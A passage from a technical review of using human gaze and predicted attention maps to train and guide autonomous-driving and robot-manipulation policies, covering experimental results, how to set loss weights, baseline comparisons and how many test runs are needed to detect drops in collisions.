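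The best evidence in favour of real gaze comes from outside driving. In *GazeAct* (Pani, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), 20 people operated a two-armed robot through its cameras while an eye tracker recorded where they looked on the screen. The dataset has 12,000 demonstrations of 40 tasks, such as putting a cup on a plate. The policy is a large pretrained model that receives camera images and a written instruction. Its gaze loss is again the KL divergence between a target map and the policy's attention, with the target map as the first argument.

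On six tasks, with 100 attempts at each, they compared several sources for the target map:

| Target for the attention loss | Average success (%) |
| --- | --- |
| None | 59.5 |
| Equal weight everywhere | 49.5 |
| Centre of the image | 55.5 |
| Output of a gaze predictor | 67.2 |
| Recorded human gaze | 73.5 |

The uniform and central targets made the robot perform worse, so the benefit didn't come just from adding a second loss term. Predicted gaze gave a little over half the gain that real gaze did. *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Pani and Yang, 2026) describes an earlier method from the same group that used predicted gaze alone and raised success on a set of simulated tasks from 85.9% to 95.5%.

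None of the driving experiments compares human gaze with object masks using the same policy, data and loss. Until one does, it makes sense to try object masks first, because they are cheap and the evidence for them is stronger. When Porres and colleagues added noise to the masks to imitate a detector's errors on real images, most of the gain remained.

Human gaze could still show which objects within a class matter, which a list of classes can't. An object mask marks every car within 20 metres, including a row of parked ones, while a driver may look only at the one whose door is opening. If gaze has an advantage in driving, it should appear in scenes like that, and a test on ordinary routes could easily miss it.

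### Setting the weight

The published weights differ by a factor of 100,000:

| Experiment | Gaze or attention term | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biswas and colleagues, driving | Difference between feature distances | 0.1 |
| Banayeeanzade and colleagues, Atari | Mean squared difference | 10 |
| Banayeeanzade and colleagues, driving | Mean squared difference | 0.0001 |
| Porres and colleagues, driving | KL divergence | 10 |
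| Pani, Yuan and colleagues, robot arms | KL divergence | 0.001 |

These numbers aren't comparable, because each one multiplies a different quantity. Even with the same formula, the scale depends on small choices in the code. Banayeeanzade and colleagues divide their squared error by the number of pixels, which is 57,600 in the driving images. Without that division, the weight would have to be 57,600 times smaller to have the same effect.

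The scale of the action loss also matters. In Atari, the action loss is normally a cross-entropy over joystick moves. In driving, it is normally a squared error in steering and pedals, which can be far smaller. That may explain part of the gap between GABRIL's two weights, but the driving weight is still surprisingly low. Both maps lie between 0 and 1, so their mean squared difference can't exceed 1, and the gaze term can add at most 0.0001 to the loss. Such a small term can matter if the action loss is also tiny or barely changes in some direction, but a reader would need evidence that it did.

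*GazeAct* has the clearest test of what happens when the weight is wrong. The entries are successful attempts out of 100, so they can be read as percentages:

| Task | No gaze | $\lambda=0.001$ | $\lambda=0.01$ | $\lambda=10$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Put cup on plate | 39 | 64 | 42 | 24 |
| Average of six tasks | 59.5 | 73.5 | 58.0 | 38.0 |

For the cup, the 95% confidence intervals are 30 to 49 without gaze and 54 to 73 at the best weight, so the improvement is unlikely to come from chance variation between attempts. The benefit disappeared at ten times the best weight. At a weight of 10, the gaze term seriously harmed performance, presumably because matching the gaze map then counted for more in training than moving the robot correctly.

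The six tasks in this comparison probably make the chosen weight look better than it is, because the headline results come from the same attempts as the comparison. On the twelve other tasks that Pani and colleagues tested, success rose from 42.3% to 51.1%. This 8.8-point gain is smaller than the 14 points on the first six tasks, but still substantial.

The value 0.001 is a poor default for driving models. Porres and colleagues also used a KL divergence with the target first, tried weights from 0.1 to 10, and found that high weights worked best. The results differ possibly because the robot policy began with attention patterns from extensive pretraining, which a strong gaze term could disrupt, while CIL++ had to learn its attention from driving data.

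A better starting point than a published weight is the relative size of the two gradients, which determine how strongly each term changes the network:

$$r=\lambda\,\frac{\|\nabla L_{\text{gaze}}\|}{\|\nabla L_{\text{action}}\|}$$

The engineer computes both gradients over the layers that the two terms share, averaged over a few hundred batches. If the action gradient has a length of 0.02 and the gaze gradient a length of 5, a weight of 0.0004 gives a ratio of 0.1. That is a cautious starting point, but none of these experiments reports its ratio, so no best value has been established. The ratio drifts during training, so it needs checking more than once.

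From there, the engineer tries higher and lower weights, in steps of about three, and also tries zero. The search should continue until the weights on both sides of the best one give worse results. Neither of the two published searches did this. The best weight for CIL++ was the highest that Porres and colleagues tried, and the best in *GazeAct* was the lowest above zero, so both methods might do better with weights that weren't tried.

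The weight on the gaze loss should be chosen by closed-loop driving performance on validation routes, with several training runs per weight. Agreement with gaze is a poor guide because it normally keeps rising with the weight, and Biswas and colleagues' gaze-only policy had the best agreement but a driving score of 0.42. At the chosen weight, one more training run should use gaze maps shuffled between frames. If the resulting policy drives just as well, the improvement doesn't come from where the driver was looking at that moment.

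## Feeding predicted human attention into a driving system

A gaze loss uses human gaze only while the driving policy is training. Another option is to train a gaze predictor first and run it in the car, so that its map becomes one of the policy's inputs. If $o$ is the camera image and $\hat g=h(o)$ is the map that the predictor $h$ makes from it, the map can enter the policy $\pi$ in three ways:

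$$\begin{aligned}
\text{selecting:}\quad & a=\pi\big(o_{\text{small}},\ \text{crop}(o,\hat g)\big)\\
\text{weighting:}\quad & a=\pi\big(w(\hat g)\odot o\big)\\
\text{accompanying:}\quad & a=\pi\big(o,\ \hat g\big)
\end{aligned}$$

Selecting gives the policy a low-resolution copy of the whole image, plus full-detail crops of the areas where predicted attention is highest. Weighting multiplies each pixel or feature by a number that increases with predicted attention. Accompanying leaves the image unchanged and adds the attention map as an extra input channel.

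The predictor takes the same image as input as the policy does, so its map adds no information about the scene. With enough driving data, a large policy could learn $h$. Any benefit must come from the gaze recordings that trained the predictor, from saving computation, or from making the driving task easier to learn.

A gaze loss adds no computation after training, whereas a predictor has to run on every frame before the policy can act. The small predictor in *AEGIS* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) takes 5 milliseconds per image. If a car with three cameras running at 20 frames per second processed the images one at a time, the predictor would take up 15 of every 50 milliseconds.

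A single wrong map matters more when the predictor runs in the car, because it affects the action at that moment. One wrong map among thousands of training frames has little effect on a policy trained with a gaze loss. A policy that uses the predictor while driving can learn to allow for its usual mistakes, but only if it trains on predicted maps rather than recorded gaze.

An attention predictor could help a driving policy in unfamiliar scenes because it can learn from accident videos, which show driving that no policy should imitate, and engineers can retrain it separately. But the predictor may also fail in the same scenes as the policy, giving it a misleading attention map where an accurate one would help most.

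### Full detail only where the predictor points

Xia (2019), in *Driver Eye Movements and the Application in Autonomous Driving*, built a selecting model on the pattern of the fovea and the blurrier vision around it. The gaze predictor trains first, on recordings of people watching driving videos. The driving model then works in three steps:

1. It processes the whole dashcam frame at low resolution and predicts where a human driver would look.
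2. It cuts high-resolution patches from those places.
3. It combines the low-resolution frame with the patches to predict the car's speed.

In an invented example, a model processes a 1,280 × 720 frame (921,600 pixels) as a copy at a quarter of the width and height (57,600 pixels) plus two full-detail patches of 240 × 240 (115,200 pixels together). If computation grows in proportion to the number of pixels, this takes 19% of the computation needed for the full frame. A pedestrian who is 20 pixels wide in the original is still 20 pixels wide inside a patch, but only five outside it. If the same computation were spread evenly over the frame, the pedestrian would be about nine pixels wide anywhere. The design therefore helps only if the predictor usually puts the patches where detail is needed.

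Xia compared the model with sharp patches to a baseline that processes the whole frame at a single resolution, using the same number of arithmetic operations. The model with patches predicted speed more accurately. Xia also reports that predicted gaze helped most in critical situations involving pedestrians. But the baseline lacks both the gaze and the sharp patches, so this comparison can't separate the value of human gaze from the value of having sharp detail somewhere in the frame.

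The test was open-loop, and the model predicted only the car's speed.

### The map as an extra input

The simplest way to feed a predicted attention map into a driving system is to add it to the camera image as a fourth channel beside red, green and blue. Scheuchenstuhl, Ulmer and colleagues, in *Enhancing Robot Learning through Learned Human-Attention Feature Maps*, did this for an object detector on miniature race cars. They trained the attention predictor on the gaze of people who drove the cars by remote control through an on-board camera. The ordinary detector's accuracy fell by 25% when the test images were made much darker and by 10% when they were made much brighter, while the accuracy of the detector with the fourth channel held steady. But this difference appeared only without mosaic augmentation, a standard training method that combines several images into one. With it, the two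 detectors did equally well, so augmentation gave the same robustness without requiring gaze data.

Scheuchenstuhl and colleagues also trained a policy to imitate the drivers, this time with the recorded gaze marked on the images. The marks lowered the prediction error when training data was scarce but made little difference with all 16,000 samples. Recorded gaze is a risky input because drivers look into a bend before they steer into it, so the marks may reveal the action in advance, much as a record of past actions does. Gaze predicted from the image alone can't reveal the driver's intention in this way, but the experiment didn't test predicted gaze. It also measured errors only on recorded data.

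M2DA, from Xu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *M2DA*, is a full driving system with three cameras and a lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Xu and colleagues call it the first end-to-end driving system to use driver attention, although Xia's model is five years older. It combines weighting and accompanying:

1. A gaze predictor produces a map for the front camera image, and the system uses the map to reweight a copy of that image.
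2. Separate encoders turn the camera images, the reweighted copy and the lidar data into features.
3. A fusion module uses the combined features to look up related details, first in the lidar features and then in the image features.
4. A transformer predicts ten future positions for the car, a grid of surrounding objects, and the state of traffic lights and stop signs.
5. A controller converts the positions into steering, throttle and braking, and a hand-written safety rule can adjust the result.

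The predictor trains first, on DR(eye)VE, BDD-A, DADA-2000 and a fourth dataset collected from 28 people watching videos of Chinese urban highways. The driving model then trains on 200,000 frames of a rule-based expert driving in CARLA. Xu and colleagues stress that Interfuser, an earlier system, needed 3 million frames. But M2DA also benefits from Interfuser's data, because it starts with Interfuser's trained weights in the parts the two systems share and keeps them frozen.

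More worryingly, the printed KL term in the predictor's loss puts the prediction first. The full loss is 0.9 times KL, minus 0.1 times correlation, minus 0.1 times similarity. In the four-region street scene used earlier to compare loss functions, this formula gives a loss of −0.04 for map A, which almost misses the pedestrian, and 0.04 for map B, which covers the pedestrian, so training would favour A. With the human map first, the losses would be 0.09 and 0.02, and training would favour B. If the code follows the paper, the loss does little to train M2DA's predictor to mark small regions that drivers only sometimes look at.

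Xu and colleagues tested M2DA in closed loop on ten routes in CARLA's Town05, and ran each test three times:

| Version | Driving score | Route completed (%) | Infraction factor | Vehicle collision rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No attention, simple fusion | 51.6 ± 3.4 | 88.9 ± 2.5 | 0.57 ± 0.05 | 0.09 |
| No attention, new fusion | 69.8 ± 5.6 | 95.1 ± 4.6 | 0.72 ± 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Attention, new fusion | 72.6 ± 5.7 | 89.7 ± 7.8 | 0.80 ± 0.05 | 0.02 |

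The new fusion module added 18.2 points to the driving score, and predicted attention added 2.8. The 2.8-point gain is half the spread between test runs, so it could be chance. The rise in the infraction factor is more encouraging. The car covered 6% less distance and so had fewer chances to break a rule, but at an unchanged rate of infractions, this would raise the factor only from 0.72 to about 0.73. The collision rate fell by two-thirds, but the paper gives no unit for it, so it is hard to tell how many collisions this represents.

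Even a solid gain wouldn't show that human attention caused it. The predictor has a recurrent layer, which combines successive frames, while the driving model receives only the current one. The map may therefore also give the driving model information about what is moving.

### A predictor that guides training and then stays behind

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and learns from rewards. It soon reaches situations for which there is no recorded human gaze to compare with its attention. A gaze predictor can supply an attention map for any situation, which is why Zhuang and colleagues use one in AEGIS. They use the map only as a target for a loss during training, so the finished agent drives without the predictor.

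Twenty people drove in a virtual-reality version of CARLA while their gaze was recorded. Each person drove six scenarios of about five minutes each, which gave 1.2 million frames with gaze data. In one scenario, the driver follows a car that may brake suddenly. In another, the driver turns left across oncoming traffic. In the other four, parked or waiting vehicles hide a pedestrian or a car.

The predictor trains on these recordings. The agent then receives three consecutive images, computes attention weights over a coarse grid, and uses them to choose how hard to accelerate or brake. A conventional controller handles the steering. For the first 500 training steps, the loss includes 0.05 times the KL divergence between predicted human attention and the agent's attention weights. After that, the agent's attention can develop without this constraint.

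The simulator gives the agent the correct class of every pixel, such as road, car or pedestrian, instead of an ordinary camera image. This removes most of the difficulty of recognising a pedestrian.

Zhuang and colleagues trained five agents per method and tested them in a town not used in training. An agent succeeded if it reached its destination without a collision. One baseline was the same agent without the attention loss. Another baseline first imitated the human drivers' actions, then trained with reinforcement learning.

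| Success rate (%) | Following, training town | Following, new town | Left turn, training town | Left turn, new town |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With predicted attention | 64 | 62 | 71 | 65 |
| Without it | 35 | 18 | 71 | 33 |
| Human actions first | 69 | 46 | 73 | 23 |

In the left-turn scenario, predicted human attention made no difference in the training town but nearly doubled the success rate in the new one. The unguided agent may have learned to rely on a cue specific to the first town. Pictures of the agents' attention support this explanation, since the unguided agent focused on the pavement while the guided agent focused on the oncoming car.

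However, the results vary widely. For car following in the new town, the guided agents had a mean success rate of 62%, with a standard deviation of 48 points. If that is the spread across the five agents, some must have succeeded almost every time and others almost never. The guided agents' lead in the new town is about 1.6 standard errors in both scenarios, which is suggestive but not conclusive.

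For the hidden pedestrians and cars, Zhuang and colleagues also replaced the human target with random masks and with class activation maps, which highlight the image regions that contribute most to a network's output and require no gaze data.

| Success rate (%) | Pedestrian visible early | Pedestrian hidden until late | Car hidden at junction | Oncoming car seen through gaps | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
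| No target | 21 | 59 | 75 | 70 | 56 |
| Random masks | 23 | 43 | 72 | 65 | 51 |
| Class activation maps | 63 | 63 | 83 | 77 | 72 |
| Predicted human attention | 66 | 72 | 84 | 79 | 75 |

Random masks made driving slightly worse, so an arbitrary target doesn't help. Class activation maps gave about four-fifths of the gain from human attention, but roughly doubled the training time. By far the largest improvement came where the pedestrian is briefly visible before disappearing behind parked cars, where looking at the right place early should help.

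The agents still make attention-related mistakes. In one, the agent kept its attention on the corner of a bend, and the car hit the vehicle ahead. To imitate real perception, Zhuang and colleagues replaced the perfect labels with the output of a network that labels ordinary images. The guided agents then succeeded in 57% of car-following tests and 55% of left turns, so they tolerated the network's labeling errors fairly well.

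### Gaze and brain signals from the same drivers

Some of the same researchers had already tried to guide a policy with both gaze and brain activity. In *Enhancing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems Through Synchronized Human Behavior Data*, Duan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) recorded 12 people driving in CARLA, using an eye-tracking headset and electroencephalography (EEG), which measures the brain's electrical activity through scalp electrodes. A classifier used the EEG signal to estimate whether the driver intended to brake.

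They first trained their policy on 3 million frames from a rule-based expert, then froze its perception network and fine-tuned its decision-making part on 12,000 frames of human data. During fine-tuning, the policy was trained to predict the driver's attention map, the intention to brake, or both, alongside its own path. The attention map is therefore an extra output, as in GRIL, and the policy might not use it when driving.

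Duan and colleagues tested the policies in closed loop on the Longest6 routes:

| Guidance | Driving score | Route completed (%) | Infraction factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 50.63 ± 5.98 | 92.89 ± 0.80 | 0.62 ± 0.08 |
| Gaze | 51.39 ± 5.33 | 92.01 ± 0.97 | 0.65 ± 0.09 |
| Intention | 50.06 ± 5.81 | 90.97 ± 1.80 | 0.63 ± 0.09 |
| Gaze and intention | 50.59 ± 6.12 | 91.39 ± 0.80 | 0.63 ± 0.09 |
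| Gaze and true intention labels | 51.28 ± 6.17 | 92.03 ± 0.98 | 0.64 ± 0.08 |

The improvement from gaze is 0.76 points with a spread of five to six, though the abstract describes it as significant. The paper also doesn't report whether the unguided policy had the same extra training on human drives. As with M2DA, infractions and route completion both fell slightly. This might mean that attention guidance makes policies more cautious, but with differences this small, that is only a guess.

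Intention guidance didn't help. Duan and colleagues attribute this to the EEG classifier, which was right only 60–70% of the time, and to small timing errors between the human and machine recordings. The first explanation is doubtful because, when they replaced the classifier's output with what appear to be the true labels (last row of the table), the score was still no higher than with gaze alone. Better EEG decoding may therefore not be enough. Drivers also react at different speeds, so even a correct label may arrive at the wrong moment for the policy.

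### Image regions inside a language model's reasoning

Many recent driving policies are language models that accept images and write out reasoning before they plan a path. A sentence such as "slow down for the pedestrian" doesn't show which pedestrian it refers to, or whether the model has located one. FocusDrive, which Liu and colleagues presented in September 2026, makes the model point to a place in the image.

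The driving model divides the front camera image into a grid of 34 × 60 cells and has a token for each cell in its vocabulary. When the model writes a cell's token, that cell's visual features are added to the context it uses to write the rest of its answer. A typical answer describes one object, points to its cell, states an action such as slowing down, and then gives the planned path.

Liu and colleagues used the same pointing mechanism in two separately trained models, a gaze model and a planner. The gaze model trains on the road images and gaze maps in W3DA. In safety-critical scenes it reached a KL divergence of 0.96, compared with 1.11 for the best earlier model. The planner learns where to point from objects marked by hand, so its results support using human judgements of relevance but don't show that gaze helps.

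The planner trains in three stages. In the first, it learns to describe objects and point to them. In the second, it learns complete answers, and 13.1% of the scenes have an annotated object. In the third, it writes 16 answers for each scene, and training reinforces those whose planned paths score above the average of the 16.

The test, NAVSIM, falls between open-loop and closed-loop testing. For each recorded scene, the planner produces one four-second path, and a simulation moves the car along it while the other road users follow their recorded movements. The score (0 to 100) combines collisions, staying on the road, time to collision, comfort and progress. FocusDrive scored 88.9 after the second stage and 91.1 after the third. The baseline, a similar model that reasons only in text, scored 87.6 and 90.2.

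Other versions, tested after the second stage, show where the 1.3-point gain comes from. Writing the object's position as ordinary coordinates raised the baseline from 87.6 to 88.2, so nearly half of the gain came from telling the model which object matters and where it is, without the new tokens. Pointing to a cell gave 88.6 without the first training stage and 88.9 with it. Most of these steps are only a few tenths of a point, and Liu and colleagues report no repeated training runs.

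A planner that points to objects can still pick the wrong one, and the imbalance in its labels makes some mistakes more likely. Vehicles make up 84.43% of the annotated objects, pedestrians 2.92% and bicycles 0.10%. The planner can also point to only one object per answer, so it can't mark both a braking car and a cyclist.

### When the predictor misses a cyclist

Suppose a cyclist is about to leave a side road 30 metres ahead, near the right edge of the image. Because of the centre bias in its training data, the predictor puts almost all its weight on the road and almost none on the cyclist.

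In a selecting design, both full-detail patches cover the road. The cyclist, 24 pixels wide in the original image, is six pixels wide in the small copy and may look like a post. Without the small copy, the cyclist would be missing. A weighting design keeps every pixel but reduces the contrast around the cyclist. If the cyclist's jacket is 100 brightness levels lighter than the hedge behind it, a weight of 0.02 leaves a difference of two levels, which camera noise can hide.

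The planner can't repair this. Let $T$ be the step that crops or weights the image. If the street with the cyclist and the same street without one look identical after that step, the planner has to act identically in both:

$$T(o_{\text{cyclist}})=T(o_{\text{clear}})\quad\Rightarrow\quad \pi\big(T(o_{\text{cyclist}})\big)=\pi\big(T(o_{\text{clear}})\big)$$

More driving data wouldn't help, because the missing detail never reaches the planner. Restoring it requires either a better attention predictor or another way to get the image to the planner.

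In a closed-loop test, a car at 50 km/h travels seven metres for every half-second the predictor takes to find a cyclist waiting at the roadside. As the car approaches, the cyclist also moves further towards the edge of the image, where the predictor is least likely to mark anything.

The designs differ in how much of the scene reaches the planner by another route:

| Design | What still shows the cyclist | Cost of keeping it |
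| --- | --- | --- |
| Periphery and fovea, Xia | A low-resolution copy of the frame | Little, but fine detail is gone |
| Fourth channel, Scheuchenstuhl and colleagues | The original colour image | Full-image processing plus the predictor |
| M2DA, Xu and colleagues | The original front image | A second pass through the image encoder, plus the predictor |
| AEGIS, Zhuang and colleagues | All the input images | No predictor when driving |
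| FocusDrive, Liu and colleagues | The whole front image | Full-image processing, plus the text written before the path |

M2DA's lidar doesn't help with this cyclist, because its grid ends 28 metres ahead of the car. In AEGIS, the predictor's mistake affects training, where the agent learns to give cyclists less attention. The agent can correct this later if its training includes enough collisions with cyclists and they lower its reward.

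Keeping the full image makes it possible to recover from a wrong map but doesn't guarantee it. If the map was nearly always right in training, the policy may have learned to ignore areas the map leaves dark. FocusDrive could likewise point to the car ahead and write a plan that accounts only for that car, even though the cyclist is in the image.

Two simple changes would make a policy less dependent on the map. In a weighting design, a minimum weight keeps unmarked regions visible. With $w=0.3+0.7\hat g$, the jacket would still differ from the hedge by at least 30 levels, though the map would emphasise important regions less strongly. In a design that keeps the full image, training can blank out the map at random, or erase one road user from the map but not the image, so that the policy has to brake for some cyclists the map doesn't show.

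## Testing whether human-like attention makes driving safer

The claim that human-like attention makes driving safer is a chain of four claims:

1. The model's attention map matches where people look.
2. The model's decisions depend on the regions where the two maps match.
3. Depending on those regions prevents collisions.
4. The improvement holds on real roads.

Each claim can be true while the next one is false, so each needs its own evidence.

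### What each link needs

Researchers can check whether a model's attention matches human attention by comparing it with recorded gaze, using a score such as KL divergence. A heat map that covers a pedestrian is evidence of that match, not of safer driving. A gaze loss rewards the map itself, so a policy can learn to highlight the pedestrian while still braking in response to the dashboard light. Published heat maps are also usually a few examples that the researchers picked.

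To show that decisions depend on the matched regions, researchers have to change those regions and measure the effect on the decision, as in the cue tests described earlier. They also have to run the same test on a policy trained without gaze. Suppose removing the pedestrian lowers the braking force by 0.6 in the gaze-trained policy and by 0.2 in the ordinary one, while removing a litter bin of the same size lowers it by 0.05 in both. That would be good evidence that gaze training made the policy rely more on the pedestrian, and didn't just make it more sensitive to any change in the image.

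A policy can base its decision on a pedestrian and still hit them, for example by braking too late. Closed-loop tests are needed to show that collisions fall. GABRIL, the CIL++ attention loss, M2DA and AEGIS have been tested this way, but only in CARLA. These tests also need to report speed and distance covered, because a slow car hits fewer things regardless of what it attends to. If collisions fall because of better attention, the improvement should be large where pedestrians step out and close to zero on empty roads.

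Simulators leave out low sun, dirty lenses and pedestrians who stop because they have seen the car. The final test must therefore compare real cars with and without gaze training on comparable roads.

### What to compare a gaze-trained model with

Training a driving policy with a gaze loss changes several things at once. It adds a second term to the loss, shifts the policy's attention towards the road ahead, and directs it to objects such as cars and pedestrians. The policy may also learn what drivers know about which of those objects matter. If the gaze-trained policy collides less often, comparing it with four other models can help to explain why.

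| Comparison model | What it shares with the gaze-trained model | What a win for real gaze rules out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No gaze | The network, driving data and action loss | The policy would have driven as well anyway |
| Gaze shuffled between frames | The extra loss, and maps with the usual shapes and positions | Any extra loss with gaze-like maps would help |
| Fixed centre map | The extra loss and the centre bias | Attending to the road ahead is enough |
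| Automatic object masks | The extra loss and the positions of relevant objects | An object detector could replace the eye tracker |

The shuffling has to move gaze maps between different drives, because two frames a tenth of a second apart have nearly the same gaze map, and swapping their maps changes almost nothing.

Shuffled gaze can also make a policy worse, because its targets jump around at random. In AEGIS, for example, random masks did worse than no target. Real gaze might therefore beat shuffled gaze without improving the policy. Comparing real gaze with the model without gaze guards against this mistake, and so does comparing it with the centre map, which stays fixed.

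Researchers should tune the loss weight separately for each comparison model. Reusing the weight tuned for real gaze would put the object masks at a disadvantage. The masks should also have the same blur as the gaze maps, or the two will differ in sharpness as well as source.

In a hypothetical result, the collision rate is 10% without gaze, 10% with shuffled gaze, 8% with the centre map, 6% with object masks and 5% with real gaze. Object masks achieve four of the five percentage points of reduction, so at most one point depends on recording human gaze. Reporting only the rates without gaze and with real gaze would suggest that human gaze halved collisions.

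### How many runs a test needs

Collisions are rare enough that small tests say little about them. For two models with collision rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of independent runs needed per model is approximately

$$n=\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

At 5% significance, $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96, and two equally good models will appear to differ in one comparison out of 20. At 80% power, $z_\beta$ is 0.84, and the test will detect a real difference of the assumed size four times out of five. The square of $z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta$ is 7.85.

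For a fall in collisions from 10% to 8% of runs,

$$n=\frac{7.85\times(0.09+0.0736)}{0.02^2}\approx 3{,}200$$

By the same calculation, detecting a fall from 10% to 5% would take about 430 runs per model. Detecting the difference between 6% with object masks and 5% with real gaze, as in the invented result above, would take about 8,200 runs per model.

Several of the CARLA comparisons described earlier used 10 to 40 routes per test. If a model collides in four of 40 runs, the 95% confidence interval for its collision rate is about 4% to 23%. Even a drop from four collisions to none wouldn't be statistically significant (p = 0.12 in Fisher's exact test). Comparing driving scores takes fewer runs because they measure how well each drive went, not only whether it ended in a collision. But they combine collisions with progress and other infractions, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean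 fewer collisions.

There are two good ways to reduce the number of runs. One is to test both models with the same routes, traffic and weather, and compare them run by run. Suppose both models collide in 7% of the runs, only the ordinary one in 3%, and only the gaze-trained one in 1%. The collision rates are still 10% and 8%, but about 780 paired runs are enough, because runs in which both models collide or neither does no longer add noise to the comparison.

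The other option is to test on harder scenarios. Detecting a fall from 50% to 40%, which is also a reduction of one-fifth, takes about 385 runs per model. However, the result applies only to those scenarios, and a model that does better in them might do worse in ordinary traffic.

More test runs don't reduce the variation that comes from training. Two policies trained with the same method but different random seeds can have different collision rates. If those rates have a standard deviation of two percentage points, comparing one policy per method can't reliably detect a two-point difference between methods, even with a million test runs. Detecting it reliably would take about 16 trained policies per method. Most experiments in this literature use between one and five.

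Tests on real roads require much more driving. If a car has a collision every 500,000 kilometres, detecting a one-fifth reduction takes about 177 million kilometres per model. Researchers will therefore have to rely on near misses and hard braking, which are more common, and show separately that these predict collisions.

### Guiding models that anticipate accidents

In *Mind the Gap*, Ryu and Wallraven (2026) tested whether directing a model's attention helps it predict accidents, but not whether it helps avoid them. They took 100 videos from DADA-2000, half of which show an accident, and cut the six seconds before the event into five overlapping two-second clips. The clips stop half a second before the collision so that they don't reveal the outcome by showing the impact.

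Thirty licensed drivers watched all 500 clips in random order and judged whether an accident was about to happen, while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. Five vision-language models, which accept images and text, did the same task. The researchers guided the models with text prompts about what to attend to, such as the vehicle, and with visual guidance, which used the recorded gaze to alter the video. The paper describes this alteration in one place as amplifying the parts people looked at and in another as blurring the rest.

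The table gives F1 scores for people and for two of the models. Random guessing would score about 0.5. The column headings give the time before the event.

| | 6.5–4.5 s | 4.5–2.5 s | 3.5–1.5 s | 2.5–0.5 s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| with prompts | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| with gaze maps | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
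| InternVL-3 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| with prompts | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| with gaze maps | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.59 |

People improved much more than the models as the event approached; the models hardly improved at all. Ryu and Wallraven report that the gap between people and models became significant 3.5 seconds before the event, the middle of the 4.5–2.5 second clip. In their published scores, however, Gemini with prompts still tied with people in that clip and fell clearly behind in the next one.

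Both text prompts and gaze maps improved the models' predictions, but prompts helped more. Prompts raised scores by 7% for the open models and 6.5% for the commercial ones, while gaze maps raised them by about 4% and less than 1%. An engineer can write a prompt such as "pay attention to the vehicle" without tracking anyone's eyes. The study also didn't test shuffled gaze or a centre map, so even the 4% gain might come from emphasising the middle of the road.

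The experiment also compared what the models and people attended to. For each frame, the researchers ranked seven categories, such as vehicles, humans and sky, by how much attention they received per unit of area. They measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. InternVL-3 agreed with people less than people agreed with one another, and guidance made no apparent difference to this. By this measure, the gain in accuracy didn't come with more human-like attention.

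Agreement with people also wasn't generally higher when a model was accurate. It differed significantly in only one of six comparisons between videos that a model judged well and videos that it judged badly. In that comparison, which involved ordinary driving and guidance by prompts, tau averaged 0.48 for the well-judged videos and 0.36 for the others. None of the accident comparisons showed a significant difference.

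This is evidence against a simple connection between matching people and predicting accidents, but the measure is crude. It puts every vehicle in one category, so a model scores the same for attending to a parked van as for attending to a car about to cross the driver's path. The average correlation between people's gaze maps was also only 0.71 to 0.75, which is a more realistic target for a model than 1.

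All five models are also from 2025 or earlier, and the commercial ones are versions built for speed, so current models may do better. *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that off-the-shelf models matched people's fixations in visual search without training on gaze, even when the target was absent. The paper suggests that this could help automated cars anticipate where hazards may appear, but says the idea needs to be validated on moving scenes.

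### Which part of a driver's gaze helps

A driver's gaze may serve different purposes within a few seconds, and averaging it into one map could mix useful glances with useless ones. A team at Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research investigated this in *Human and algorithmic visual attention in driving tasks* (*npj Artificial Intelligence*, February 2026). The team tracked the eyes of expert and novice drivers as they detected hazards, judged which actions the scene allowed, and looked for anomalies, according to Huanqiu's Chinese news report *最新研究:清华AIR团队揭示人类与智驾算法视觉注意力的本质差异* (2026).

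The team divided viewing into three phases. In the scanning phase, people take in the layout of the scene. In the examining phase, they study and interpret the features that matter for the task. In the reevaluating phase, they compare objects before settling on an answer.

The team then added attention maps from each phase to existing models, including the driving planners UniAD and VAD. The results below come from *From Vision to Action*, a summary by the AI consulting company OwnYourAI, and readers should check them against the journal article before relying on them. Path error is the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's.

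| Attention added | UniAD path error | UniAD collisions | VAD path error | VAD collisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.90 m | 0.29% | 0.72 m | 0.22% |
| Scanning | 0.88 m | 0.36% | 0.71 m | 0.23% |
| Examining | 0.82 m | 0.26% | 0.62 m | 0.19% |
| Reevaluating | 0.92 m | 0.30% | 0.73 m | 0.27% |

Comparing the phases is a clever control because all three maps come from human gaze but differ in when people looked. Only the examining-phase map improved every measure, and the other two raised the collision rate in both planners. If this finding holds up, it would explain some of the weak results from gaze training, since most methods mix the phases together.

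The path errors in the table are more convincing than the collision rates, which differ by tiny amounts. Researchers normally test UniAD and VAD on nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives with about 6,000 validation frames. A fall of 0.03 percentage points there means about two fewer colliding paths. By the formula above, confirming a fall from 0.29% to 0.26% would take about 480,000 independent frames per model. Tests on nuScenes are also open-loop, so a "collision" is a planned path that crosses the recorded position of another road user.

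OwnYourAI also gives results for two larger models that accept images and text. Adding attention from the examining phase didn't help DriveLM, which answers questions about driving scenes (its score went from 0.606 to 0.600), but it raised the captioning score of TOD³Cap, which describes individual objects in a scene, from 120.3 to 139.3. The study's interpretation, according to Internet Info Agency (2026), is that large models don't firmly connect words to particular objects, and that human attention can supply this connection without more large-scale pretraining.

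### Warning human drivers

Attention models could also make driving safer by helping human drivers, and ordinary collision warnings could be much better. *Modeling Drivers' Risk Perception via Attention to Improve Driving Assistance* (Biswas, Gideon and colleagues, 2024) used recordings of 37 Boston-area drivers, who each used a car with forward collision warning for four weeks. The cars gave 2,033 warnings, and observers had classed 92.2% of them as a nuisance or as cases where a crash was unlikely.

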